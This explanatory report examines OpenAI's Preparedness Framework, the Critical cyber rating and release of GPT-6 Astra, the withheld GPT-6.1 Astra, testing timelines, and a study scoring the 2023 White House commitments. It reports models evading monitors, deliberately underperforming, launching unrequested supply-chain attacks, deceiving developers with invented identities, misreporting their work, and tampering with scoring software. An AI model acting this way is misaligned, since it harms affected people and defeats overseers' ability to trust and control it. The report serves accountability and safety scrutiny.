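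To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest it may have. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. OpenAI may add "deep dives", such as work by human experts or outside laboratories. The scores alone don't determine the decision, which also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

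The Safety Advisory Group reviews this evidence and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. Its independence is limited because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, also makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has to approve a release.

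### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The tests behind this announcement were only a few days old. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

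Other work on Astra continued under the stricter controls. The framework's text can be read as either forbidding or allowing this. On one reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had written its Critical standard. On the other, work could continue because OpenAI had not yet found the model to be Critical, and the framework requires only additional safeguards when a model is forecast to reach that level.

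On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical. The evidence varies in quality, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets it out in more detail. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

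The expert-led tests are more convincing. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but were not allowed to contribute ideas of their own. Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser in 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

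Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave a more reserved assessment. In Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The first Critical condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI could probably have defended a High rating. It chose the stricter rating, which suggests that the framework had some influence on the decision, although a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is.

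It is hard to tell how close the decision was. The card gives numerical thresholds for biology. For instance, on a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the preliminary threshold for concern was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. The text of the cyber chapter gives no such number for Critical, so an outsider can't repeat OpenAI's reasoning and check that it leads to the same level.

Outside support came three months later, when AISI published its results on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in all 12 attempts. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. AISI gave the models only an objective, which is close to the second Critical condition. But nobody was defending the network, some of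 its Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Why a Critical model could still go on sale

No level in the framework requires a model to stay in the laboratory. OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, the highest level, once it judges the model's safeguards sufficient, as it can with a model rated High.

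OpenAI's case for releasing Astra on September 3 considers two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: an attacker could misuse it, or it could act without authorisation. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters, and applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions, at first to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), with access for other defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To counter unauthorised action, OpenAI relied on better alignment training and a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were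 sufficient.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting 8.5% through would be a poor result if the model's own refusals were the last safeguard, but an attacker would also have to get past the filters and the account checks. The test doesn't show how often an attacker would get past all of them.

A bigger worry is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI concedes in its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that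 Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, and it released Astra knowing that this had become less reliable. It deserves credit for publishing the finding, which few outsiders could have made.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* declared the safeguards sufficient under the framework, without mentioning a revised version or a general standard for Critical safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the text first, so it did not clearly break a promise. But if it still had no written standard by then, it lost the main benefit of setting a rule in advance.

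OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the framework had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same update, called the standard for High models "super vague" and complained that sufficiently minimising the risk sounds necessary and sufficient at any level of dangerous capability. The commentary predates Astra, but its objection applies to the release. A critic could accept every figure in the system card and still disagree with OpenAI about whether the framework allowed the release.

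Nobody could have written a detailed safeguard standard in April 2025 for a model that didn't exist yet, but by September 2026 OpenAI knew what Astra could do, so this was largely no longer an excuse. The release shows that a Critical rating triggers real precautions, including some that inconvenience paying customers, but not that the framework could have stopped the release if the leadership had wanted to go ahead.

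### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the public a partial check on OpenAI's account. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of tests in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology, and says the government works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models are widely used. AISI also tests safeguards by trying to bypass them. Every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

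AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results, which AISI published on September 28. AISI gave the model a security task in a simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that others rely on, though nobody had asked it to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

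Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The reply was ambiguous, so some of these runs are arguably excusable, but Astra had no good reason to assume it had approval when it suspected that nobody had read its request.

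These percentages may come from only a few runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, it would have needed at least 48 runs per model to get both 29.2% and 6.3%. With 48 runs each, Astra would have attacked 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol three times. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the exact rates would be rather uncertain.

The finding seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares AISI's result with the results of four of OpenAI's own tests. Lower numbers are better in each row.

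| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks planted targets outside the assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

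Both sets of results can be right. The planted-targets test grew out of the attack on Hugging Face, so it covers a kind of misconduct that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of that test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and the effect may have carried over to some situations better than to others. AISI's test also measures willingness and skill together. A weaker model might attempt supply-chain attacks just as often but complete fewer of them, so part of the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% could come from Astra's greater ability, though a completed attack does the same harm either way.

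AISI says the main limitation is that the environment was simulated, and Astra may have behaved differently after noticing this. The institute also notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. AISI's result is a good example of why OpenAI needed the warning it added to its system card on September 9, before AISI published. OpenAI warned there that a failure rate of zero in OpenAI's own tests does not establish that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

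The finding reached the public 25 days after the release, so early customers chose Astra without knowing about it. OpenAI may have known earlier, since AISI had done the tests before the launch, but the publication date doesn't show whether it did. The Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra also appeared after its release, when the model had been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had stricter safeguards. AISI at least publishes findings under its own name, while Irregular's results on Astra appear in OpenAI's system card, where OpenAI controls the presentation.

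Less is public about the American side. In its August 7 post, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra but didn't name them, so the post doesn't show whether CAISI took part or what access it had. OpenAI's documents also don't describe a legal duty to submit a model to CAISI before release. The Preparedness Framework provides for outside evaluation when the company thinks a release warrants it and when it is "available and feasible". In presenting its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal requirements OpenAI names are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a European code of practice, neither of which is a federal testing rule. This is consistent with a voluntary arrangement, although a company's own documents can't prove what federal law requires.

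### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On September 28, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, news broke that the company had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes most of the details to the Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

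Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that, besides pushing ahead without permission and turning to unsafe outside tools, the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. It had also improved by becoming less "lazy" when a task got difficult. These results may be related. An agent that keeps trying after the first obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are meant to stop it, and training for persistence can make it worse at recognizing those.

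The evidence for all this comes from OpenAI. AISI's supply-chain finding appeared on the same day, but it concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The GPT-6 Astra card contains dozens of scores, but neither Rai nor Mint gives a failure rate, a number of tests or a limit for GPT-6.1. The closest thing to a measurement is the statement in Rai's report that GPT-6.1 showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

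Outside experts welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for government-led regulation with enforceable limits.

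Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the principle that unsafe products shouldn't be sold, but it is less useful for deciding which agents to release, because every agent on the market fails sometimes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, worked round 19% of the warnings in OpenAI's test. Someone therefore has to decide how much failure is too much. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released so far did not show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

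It is also unclear what happened to the model. Rai writes that OpenAI shelved the release, Mint's headline says that OpenAI paused it, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, describes it as cancelled. Neither Rai nor Mint reports whether OpenAI continued training the same base model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. If it is a repaired GPT-6.1, OpenAI delayed a product by roughly two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned release date in October. If GPT-6.2 came from a separate training run, OpenAI may have written off an expensive model, which would be a greater sacrifice.

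Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned launch at an awkward moment, which is better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of commercial interest, because the two partly coincided. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so even a company with no safety commitments might have held this model back to fix it.

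### Where the bar might be

When a company releases one model and withholds the next, outsiders can work out roughly the highest score it will accept if it publishes both models' scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a 19% rate of working round warnings. If GPT-6.1 Astra had scored 30% on the same test and OpenAI had withheld it for that reason, the limit would lie between 19% and 30%, and anyone could check the next model against that range. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

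Jain's "bar" may be a fixed limit on each kind of failure, or a rule that a new model must not behave worse than the one before it, which would fit the report that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor. The two rules can lead to different decisions, because a fixed limit applies however bad the predecessor was. Under the comparative rule, GPT-6 Astra passes on the OpenAI tests in the table, where it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and fails on AISI's, where it did worse, so the outcome would depend on whose tests OpenAI counted. Or OpenAI may have had no rule beyond the judgement of the people in charge, which the Preparedness Framework also allows.

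## Time allowed for testing: OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3

In April 2025, about a year and a half before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, people who tested its models complained that the company no longer gave them enough time. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes an April 11 Financial Times report in which eight people said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. One of these models was o3, which reasons in writing before it answers and which OpenAI was preparing to release. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

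A company that cuts testing from months to days to keep up with its competitors seems to have put speed before safety, unless the shorter tests find the same problems, in which case it has only become more efficient.

### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

The testers said the tests had become less thorough and that they had fewer resources to find and reduce risks. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the o3 tests: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." The same person called the hurry "reckless". Another source said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

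The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* covers two complaints that are more specific. The first is that OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models but reportedly did so only for older, less capable ones. Fine-tuning means training a model further on specialised data, in this case to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The second complaint is that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then continued developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

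The fine-tuning complaint, that OpenAI had left out the most demanding version of the test, is worth examining, but it became broader as it was retold. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports researchers as saying that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* does cover biological tests, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from them that neither model had reached the High level.

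OpenAI didn't deny in its reply that the testing period had become shorter, but said that automation had made its testing more efficient and so reduced the time needed. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. On fine-tuning, OpenAI said that no standard requirement existed, that it followed best practice and that it documented its methods openly. It described the tested checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models, and said it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks.

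### GPT-4o in one week

A similar complaint had surfaced the year before, about the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

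A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous but speaking for the company, confirmed that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but thought the week had been enough. The team had held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with the leadership that if the team found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed.

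These preparations count in OpenAI's favour. Testers can achieve more in a week after weeks of rehearsal than in a month without preparation, and the earlier version meant the company could act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future, but did not say how much.

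Outside red teamers tested GPT-4o for far longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 of them worked on successive versions from early March to late June 2024. About ten weeks of that testing came before the May launch, and the rest followed while OpenAI was still holding back some multimedia features. So both "one week" and "nearly four months" accurately describe the testing of GPT-4o.

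### What the six months contained

The time spent testing GPT-4 is just as hard to establish. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and then, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, spent the time until launch testing it, improving it and building safeguards. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned", which includes much more than testing. A commenter in the online discussion *o3 oh my* sees no reason to attribute the gap to safety testing at all, since OpenAI may have needed those months to finish the product.

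Despite the long testing period, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, called its own tests of GPT-4 "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

How long testers had with o3 depends on when the count starts. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, it invited outsiders to apply for access to test it, according to Coconote's transcript of the announcement. Some of them may have worked with an early version for months. The eight people may have been counting only from when a near-final version arrived.

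The periods that OpenAI or the testers have confirmed are these. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR.

| Model | Tester | Time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI and outside experts | About six months, including repairs | Several, from early to final |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Launch model |
| GPT-4o | Outside red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Successive snapshots |
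| GPT-4.5 | METR | Access began a week before release | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints |

The fall from six months to days overstates the change, because the first row covers a whole programme of work and the others cover single groups of testers. But one or two weeks is still a short time for an outside group to test a model, regardless of how long GPT-4's testing took.

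### What automation can shorten

Automated tests consist of many separate tasks, and a company can run them side by side. Repairs have to happen in order, because nobody can retest a fix before someone has made it. If the tests need W hours of machine time, m machines share the work, and the team goes through r rounds of repair and retesting that take c hours each, the total is roughly

T = W/m + r × c.

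Suppose the tests require 10,000 machine-hours, the team has 1,000 machines, and repairs take three rounds of a week each. The tests then take ten hours and the repairs take three weeks. Having ten times as many machines would save the team nine hours.

Automation is therefore very good at repeating a known test, including for rare behaviour. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scored it. At that rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the cheating at least once, and a computer can run 300 attempts quickly. Testers can also reuse earlier discoveries, as OpenAI did when it reran previously successful jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra. A weakness that once took an expert two months to find might now take an hour to check.

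To discover a new ability, someone has to suspect it exists, design a test for it, and work out whether a failure comes from the model or from the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new methods, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that went wrong.

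TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR expected that more effort would have led to higher performance. Its results were still useful, since they included the cheating, but they were closer to a lower bound on o3's abilities than to a measurement of them.

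More time would not have solved every problem with the testing. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but without access to the model's internal reasoning, it couldn't be sure it would have noticed. Charnock and colleagues treat time, access to the model and information about it as separate needs, and suggest that better access can partly make up for a short testing period.

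The report about GPT-4's late-discovered abilities is probably the best evidence that shorter tests miss things. But the accounts don't name the abilities, so outsiders can't tell whether an automated test would now catch them on the first day. Models that attack other models, such as GPT-Red, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, can also find some new weaknesses by themselves. This makes OpenAI's argument from automation stronger than it was in April 2025, but it still doesn't cover the weeks that people need to repair a model and test it again.

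### When the tested checkpoint matters

Outside experts also tested early versions of GPT-4, before the complaint about this practice arose. The best-documented example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The *o1 System Card* (2024) names two checkpoints. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content and jailbreaks on the released version, but outside red teaming and the tests for catastrophic risks used a "near-final" one. Between the two, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and formats better, and it judged that the earlier results still applied.

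The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI "did not test o1". That is too strong for the current version of the card, which includes content tests of o1, but it is right about the tests for the most serious risks.

Whether such a gap matters depends on how close the result was to the limit. If the tested version scored s, the limit is L, and later training can raise the score by at most d, the result still holds as long as s + d is below L. Learning to format tables is unlikely to push a model over a threshold it was far below, but late training might push a model over one it was just below, especially if it improves the model's use of tools or its persistence on long tasks. A little extra training can also change what a model is willing to do without changing what it knows, so OpenAI was sensible to run the refusal tests for o1 on the released version.

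The weak point is d, which OpenAI estimated by judgement. The company could have measured d by running the automated part of its catastrophic-risk tests on both checkpoints, then published the difference. If automation makes those tests as quick as OpenAI says, the company had little reason not to do this.

Longer testing can make this problem worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during a month of outside evaluation. Testers who start early therefore get more time with a version that nobody will use. The obvious remedy is a long test of an early checkpoint followed by a short test of the final model. OpenAI made this possible for o3 by giving outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but METR evaluated only earlier checkpoints.

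### How far to trust anonymous staff

The eight people could reliably report how many days the testing lasted, which version arrived, and whether a manager turned down a request for more time, but they couldn't know what a longer test would have found. Someone who tested for biological risks may not have known how much time the cyber testers had. People who were content with the schedule had less reason to talk to a reporter, so eight complaints don't show how common their view was inside OpenAI.

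The Decoder, Windows Central, City AM and Investing.com all repeat the same Financial Times article, so they add no independent evidence. Independent support comes from METR, which complained about the short time under its own name, and from OpenAI, which defended the shorter schedule instead of denying it. OpenAI's representative also confirmed the most important fact in 2024. The anonymity of the sources is a weaker objection because OpenAI agrees about the dates.

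Two former employees had also criticised OpenAI openly. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders spoke of safety work rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests. The three people in the Washington Post report feared retaliation, so legal protection for staff who report problems affects how much of this evidence becomes public.

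In September 2026 the New York Times reported on emails it had seen (the article also ran in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Two employees had warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before some of those models attacked Hugging Face. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The emails are direct evidence of schedule pressure, and better than recollections because they were written at the time, but they concern the safety of the tests themselves, not how much the tests found.

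### The dates that would settle it

A system card would resolve most of this dispute if it listed the date testing began, the date each outside group got access, the checkpoint each group tested, and the problems still open at launch. The last item is the most important, because six months of testing that leaves known problems unfixed is more worrying than a week that leaves none.

OpenAI's 2026 cards go only part of the way. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dates every correction it made after publication and notes that it built some of the alignment tests after training had ended. But the chapters on robustness and alignment don't give the dates of the tests. MindStudio, a software company's blog, reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had roughly three days with Astra. (Under an agreement of November 2026, Apollo is to spend four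 months inside OpenAI, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.)

Three days looks very short compared with the standard in the European code of practice that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework addresses. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most, but not all, model evaluations. Other testers may have had longer with Astra. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators short periods, including one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

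METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, have shown that a fuller record is practical. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that their review ran from July 21 to August 11, 2026, that it covered the system as it stood on and before July 21, and that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. The review covered a monitoring system, not a new model, but OpenAI could publish the same details for each model it releases.

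## Scoring promises from public documents: the White House commitments of 2023

OpenAI's testers saw part of the testing firsthand, but almost everyone else has to judge a company by what it chooses to publish. A set of commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 shows that some promises are easier to check this way than others.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

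1. Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they did in tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination.
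8. Use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitment on testing covers all major public releases of new models "within scope". Companies must bring in independent experts and pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. To protect model weights, a company must limit access to people who need it for their job, run a programme to detect dishonest insiders, and store the weights securely. The public reports must include the results of the adversarial tests used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy.

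These commitments cover the choice of tests and the reporting of results, but they contain no thresholds and no promise to delay a release. A company could red-team a model, find a serious problem, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

The scope is also narrow. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one, so it also covers companies behind the leaders. Under both versions, however, a company can release a cheaper model without testing it if it is no more powerful than the company's last one.

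### How the study awarded points

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. They scored 16 companies on every question, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point if the researchers found a document it had made public showing that it had done what the phrase required. They counted documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For questions about a particular model, they chose the company's flagship.

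Two of the researchers scored every question separately, giving a source and a quotation for each point. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each awarded about half of the points at random would have agreed about half the time, so 75.6% is respectable, but many scores still depended on the scorer's judgement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

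On the question about reporting adversarial tests, Microsoft got the point because its technical report on Phi-4 described what its red team had found. Google, Meta and Amazon did not. Google's Gemini report mentioned three kinds of external testing but not their results, and Meta and Amazon also described their methods without giving the results. All three still got a point for internal red teaming, which is a separate question. Each point adds 3.3 percentage points to a company's score, so publishing the results would have raised Google from 76.7% to 80%, level with Anthropic.

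Apple published its model's response rate to adversarial prompts, but it got no point for adversarial testing because it didn't report what its red teams had found. Another scorer might have given Apple the point.

### The results

The average score was 16 points out of 30 (53.3%). OpenAI scored highest with 25 points and Apple lowest with 4. The table shows the six highest-scoring companies and Apple.

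| Company | Overall | Red teaming | Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Weight security | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
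| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 34% | 17% or 23% | 64% |

Only five companies published the results of adversarial tests: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House's list.

The average score for rewards, mostly bug bounties, is low partly because of the rubric. The commitment lets a company either set up a new reward scheme or include AI in an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate questions, so Google, which extended its existing bounty programme to AI, got only 50% for doing what it had promised. If either option earned full marks, the average would rise from 34% to 50%, because eight of the 16 companies had done at least one. The other eight had done neither, which is a poor result because a reward scheme is of little use unless people hear about it.

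The study gives two averages for weight security, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. They differ because only the higher one includes three points that Palantir got by default for questions that didn't apply to it. Palantir is a data-analysis company, and the authors don't believe it develops frontier models. Default points also raise other scores. Eight companies got all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because their flagship products don't generate any. In total, 36 of the 256 points awarded were for questions that didn't apply. Without those questions, the companies earned about 50% of the possible points.

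### Disclosure is not conduct

A company gets a point only if it describes a practice convincingly, whether or not it really has the practice. The score therefore reflects both what companies do and what they disclose. If half of the companies protected their weights properly and a third of those described how, about 17% of companies would earn the points. The same result could also mean that very few companies protect their weights at all.

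Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reports, so a company may be keeping its other promises without leaving public evidence. They accept that a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. But every point for weight security went to at least one company, so they think the others could say more without helping thieves. They defend using public documents on the grounds that the promises were also public and that each company controls what it publishes.

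Because the scores rely on public documents, a company can get no credit for testing that it doesn't describe in enough detail. IBM hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but said too little about the work to get the point for external red teaming. Stability AI got the point for taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, though IBM's testing may have been more thorough.

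A company can also score well despite doing something that undermines the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the paper notes that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for red teaming o1, even though the outside red teamers had a near-final checkpoint rather than the final one, because the rubric has no question about checkpoints or how long the testers had.

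Because the score is based on public documents, it can be too low for a careful but secretive company. It can also be too high for a careless company with a good documentation team, so it isn't even a reliable minimum.

The method works much better for the commitment on public reports, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. Even so, a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Amazon signed in July 2023, when the commitment covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. If its Nova models were no more powerful than the best rival models, Amazon could argue that it never promised a report on them.

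The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed how the companies behaved. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the July group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

### A promise with thresholds, and a late report

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed a stronger text. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain what the organisation would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model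 at all if they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

This adds a rule fixed in advance, but each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. A company might therefore be able to raise a threshold just before a model reaches it and still keep its promise, as long as it publishes its reasons. Outsiders could then at least criticise the change.

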